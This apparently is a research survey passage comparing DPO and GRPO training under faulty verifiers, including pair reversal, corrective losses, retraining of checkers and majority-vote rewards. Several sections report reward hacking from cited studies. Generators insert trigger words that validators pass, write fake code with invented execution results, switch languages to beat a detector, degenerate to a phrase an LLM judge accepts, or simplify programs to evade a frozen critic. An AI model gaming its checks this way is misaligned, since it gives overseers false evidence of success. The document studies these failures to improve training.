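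Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones leaves a net signal of 67 − 1, or about 66 per cent of what clean pairs would give. This is lower than the 80 per cent for the plain policy gradient, but errors also create extra pairs by splitting some unanimous groups. With two samples per prompt, the two effects combine to exactly 80 per cent in DPO's first update, so random errors alone are a poor reason to choose one method over the other.

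Wrong verdicts affect where training ends differently for each method. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they shrink the target margin from 1/β to *D*/β, where *D* is the pass rate of right outputs minus that of wrong ones. At β = 0.1 and *D* = 0.8, the margin falls from 10 to 8. DPO's target is infinite when verdicts are repeatable, but it becomes finite if the validator draws a new error at each check. If right outputs then pass 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent, the target margin is log(81)/0.1, or about 44. Random errors can therefore restrain DPO, although its target is still far above reinforcement learning's.

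### Errors that the generator can learn to trigger

Real checkers' errors often follow a pattern. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of noise treated errors as independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight answers, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker rejects every right answer to a prompt, the prompt merely drops out of training under both methods. Errors do more harm when they depend on something the generator can change.

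Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are right, and the validator also passes any output containing a certain phrase, which occurs in four of the wrong ones. The false-pass rate is only 4/80, or 5 per cent. GRPO gives those four outputs the same advantage as the right ones. In DPO, one in six pairs prefers a wrong output with the phrase to a wrong output without it. Random errors at the same rate would reinforce different features each time, but these errors all reinforce the phrase. The validator passes more wrong outputs as the phrase becomes more common.

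Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of wrong verdicts with reinforcement learning on sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the right answer. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Failing correct answers that shared some feature mostly had the same effect, because the generator could learn to avoid that feature. When the validator failed every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

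False passes that followed a pattern were worse. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6 per cent with a clean validator. When the validator passed any output containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early and ended at 64.3 per cent. When the trigger was "python", it fell to 0.6 per cent. The generator could put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise sound solution, but with "python" it wrote imitation code and made up the result of running it, rather than just inserting the word.

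The validator's initial error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed the generator. In one test, the validator accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and in another, it accepted only those on one side. The one-sided validator passed fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the generator steadily away from the right answer.

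Using a perfect validator at every tenth update largely fixed the runs that had levelled off. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second update, and even then the generator usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Language models acting as validators can also accept bad outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 per cent of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. But false passes do not always increase as training continues. In another study, incomplete tests for Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but neither the false passes nor the effect on held-out accuracy grew over 800 updates.

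Egashira and colleagues did not train with DPO. Training on stored pairs should limit this kind of exploitation, because the generator gets no verdicts on tricks it discovers later. Training on fresh pairs removes that protection, because each round can reward the trick that the previous round made more common.

### RLAC with random verdicts and with a frozen critic

Wu and colleagues tested both a useless validator and a fixed critic. Their figures for eight-sentence biographies, before and after training, are:

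| Training | True facts | False facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Random verdicts make *D* zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. The generator trained on them ended slightly below its starting point, which confirms that RLAC's gains depend on the content of the verdicts. Wu and colleagues did not test a validator that errs one time in ten, and we can infer little about that case from this result.

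The generator got a higher FactScore with the frozen critic than with the trained one, partly because it wrote fewer facts (21.5 per biography, compared with 26.4). Leaving out uncertain claims raises the score. The biographies contained about one fewer false fact and four fewer true ones, so whether this is a worse result depends on the reader.

A frozen critic has fixed blind spots, so its false passes follow a pattern. Training favours outputs whose faults the critic overlooks, or which contain little for it to challenge. By the later rounds, 81 per cent of the claims the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60 per cent for the trained critic. If these figures come from the same model as the table, the frozen critic had become little better than chance, since 19 per cent of the claims it challenged were false, compared with about 17.5 per cent of all claims in those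 biographies.

For programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds. Wu and colleagues found that its tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and that the generator avoided detection by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. Some decline is expected, since better programs have fewer errors to expose, but the trained critic's rate stayed above 39 per cent against a generator that ended up slightly better.

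The difference in program quality was small. Accuracy rose from 91.5 per cent to 92.1 with the frozen critic and 93.3 with the trained one. These scores match those on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the trained critic's advantage over the frozen one is two problems.

### Pairs chosen by a faulty verifier

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) studied DPO on questions about images. The generator wrote four answers to each question, a Gemini model scored them without seeing the right answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

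On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 on unseen ones. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, it raised accuracy on the training questions by an average of 3.5 points across six combinations of generator and verifier. But it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on 200 unseen questions, so the training results alone would have been misleading.

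Wrong verdicts explain only part of this. When Lin ranked the answers in their true order, the gain was 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on the unseen ones. Most of what the generator learned from MMMU evidently did not carry over, regardless of who judged the answers. The verifier's mistakes account for the remaining 2.2 points, which is a small effect on a test of this size.

In one combination, 12 per cent of the pairs were reversed, compared with 1 per cent or less in the earlier table. When a verifier ranks answers by score, reversing a pair no longer takes two independent errors. A single bias, such as one towards confident wording, can put a wrong answer first and a right one last.

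Lin's remedy keeps only pairs in which the verifier is very confident about the preferred answer. In the same combination, this cut the reversed pairs to 4.6 per cent and raised the share of preferred answers that were right from 41 to 64 per cent. Filtering by the gap between the two scores made the preferred answers slightly less accurate. A wide gap may only mean that the dispreferred answer is very bad. VERI-DPO guards against this risk by limiting errors in the preferred summary.

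### Losses that correct for wrong labels

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that each pair has the same chance ε of being reversed. It subtracts some of the loss for the opposite order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} \;=\; \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the assumption holds, the average of this loss over clean and reversed labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Label smoothing adds the term that rDPO subtracts. For a pair that occurs only once, rDPO keeps increasing the margin without limit. At ε = 0.1, its gradient weight never falls below β/8, whereas DPO's falls towards zero as the margin grows. The correction works on average over many pairs but can make overshoot worse on any single pair.

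The assumption that errors reverse preference pairs fits pass/fail verdicts badly. Random errors in the verdicts reverse hardly any pairs. Much more often, they pair two outputs of equal quality, which have no correct order to recover.

Lin compared these approaches for one generator, with three training runs each, on the unseen MMMU questions:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5% |
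| DPO on all pairs, true order | 51.2% |
| rDPO | 52.0% |
| DPO weighted by the verifier's confidence | 52.4% |
| DPO on confident pairs only | 54.0% |
| DPO on confident pairs, true order | 54.8% |

Filtering for better pairs helped more than correcting the loss. It also beat training on all the pairs in their true order, so the filter must also have selected more useful questions. One question is worth about half a point, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

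Reinforcement learning has similar corrections. If a developer knows both error rates, subtracting *f*<sub>pass</sub> from each verdict and dividing by *D* restores the correct average reward but adds noise. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from corrections of this kind with real validators. They found no test of these corrections against false passes that the generator can exploit. Having a small language model recheck rejected answers was about as effective, adding 2.6 to 2.8 points, and made each update take 6 per cent longer.

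### When a better generator makes a checker look worse

A developer might respond to these problems by monitoring the validator on new outputs and retraining it when its score drops. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can backfire when the validator checks one requirement but the developer scores it against overall success.

Their measure is the chance that the validator scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and a tie counts as half. Suppose that success requires a right answer in the required format, and the validator checks only the format. Let *q* be the share of failures that have the right format. A perfect format checker always ranks a success above a badly formatted failure, but it ties with a well-formatted wrong answer. Its score is therefore

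$$(1-q)\times 1 \;+\; q \times \tfrac{1}{2} \;=\; 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

In an experiment on school mathematics, DPO taught the generator the format. *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the failures that the checker was meant to catch nearly disappeared. As a result, the checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly. A perfect checker's score would have fallen almost as far, from 0.92 to 0.52.

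Cieślak and Łubiński tested how retraining affects a checker, using a task in which language models designed programs to process heart recordings within time and memory limits. They retrained the checker on the improved generators' outputs, with overall success as the label. Its score for recognising violations of the limits in the original outputs fell from a perfect 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.91 for small neural networks, and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision-tree models.

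Correctly labelling whether the new outputs violated the limits helped, but the score still fell to 0.77 in one of the four settings because too few violations remained to learn from. Adding old outputs back to the training data kept the score at 1.00 in all four.

These were small classifiers, and nobody has shown the same damage in a validator the size of a language model. RLAC avoids the labelling problem because its validator checks the specific claim or test the critic proposed. But its critic trains on the latest outputs, so it could forget how to find a fault the generator has stopped making. Keeping some older faulty outputs in the critic's training data would be a simple precaution.

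### Verdicts with no outside check

When no outside validator is available, a common substitute is majority voting. The generator answers a question many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct.

When an answer passes only if it matches the majority answer, the verdicts can be more accurate than the majority answer itself, because other wrong answers still fail when the majority is wrong. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way and found that the majority answer was right about 70 per cent of the time, yet about 95 per cent of the verdicts were initially correct. But training makes the outputs more alike, so more of them share the majority's error. The accuracy of the verdicts fell to about 80 per cent, and nothing in the loop could reverse the decline.

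The method also trains the model to judge solutions, and drops a question if the model rejects most of the solutions that gave the majority answer. This kept the verdicts more than 90 per cent accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three models' first attempts scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting alone. Without judge training, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.0 to 64.6 per cent, slightly below plain majority voting. In another version, with unbalanced examples, the judge learned to reject everything and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

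The judge still learns from majority votes, so an error that the model consistently makes and rates as convincing can persist. Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually led to collapse, typically within about 1,000 updates. In one experiment, supplying correct labels from outside the model for a well-chosen 20 per cent of problems prevented the collapse, while labelling a random 20 per cent did not.

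### DPO and GRPO under the same errors

No study found so far trains both DPO and GRPO on the same faulty verdicts. Lin's experiments use only DPO, and the controlled studies of random and patterned errors use reinforcement learning.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the nearest comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with imitation, GRPO and DPO, then asked each model whether its answers were correct and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to "Yes". Imitation made this confidence more reliable, and GRPO and DPO made it less reliable. A generator that judges itself may therefore become a worse judge as it trains under either GRPO or DPO. The experiment did not vary the error rate of the verdicts, so it does not show which method is harmed less by wrong ones.

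The formulas suggest that the two methods magnify different mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) warns that DPO's extra weight on misordered pairs is risky if the label is wrong. Lin calculates that when the generator already orders a pair correctly by a margin *m*, reversing the label multiplies the pair's weight by *e*<sup>β*m*</sup>, which is 7.4 at β = 0.1 and *m* = 20. Refreshing the reference model, as RLAC does, temporarily removes this effect.

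GRPO does not use the margin, but it gives extra weight to rare verdicts, such as a single fail in a group of eight. With a true pass rate of 0.95 and both error rates at 0.1, about two-thirds of the fails are false, so GRPO often gives its strongest penalty to a correct output. On very hard prompts, a lone pass is usually false. GRPO should therefore be most vulnerable on the easiest and hardest prompts, and DPO on stored pairs that the generator has already learned to order correctly.
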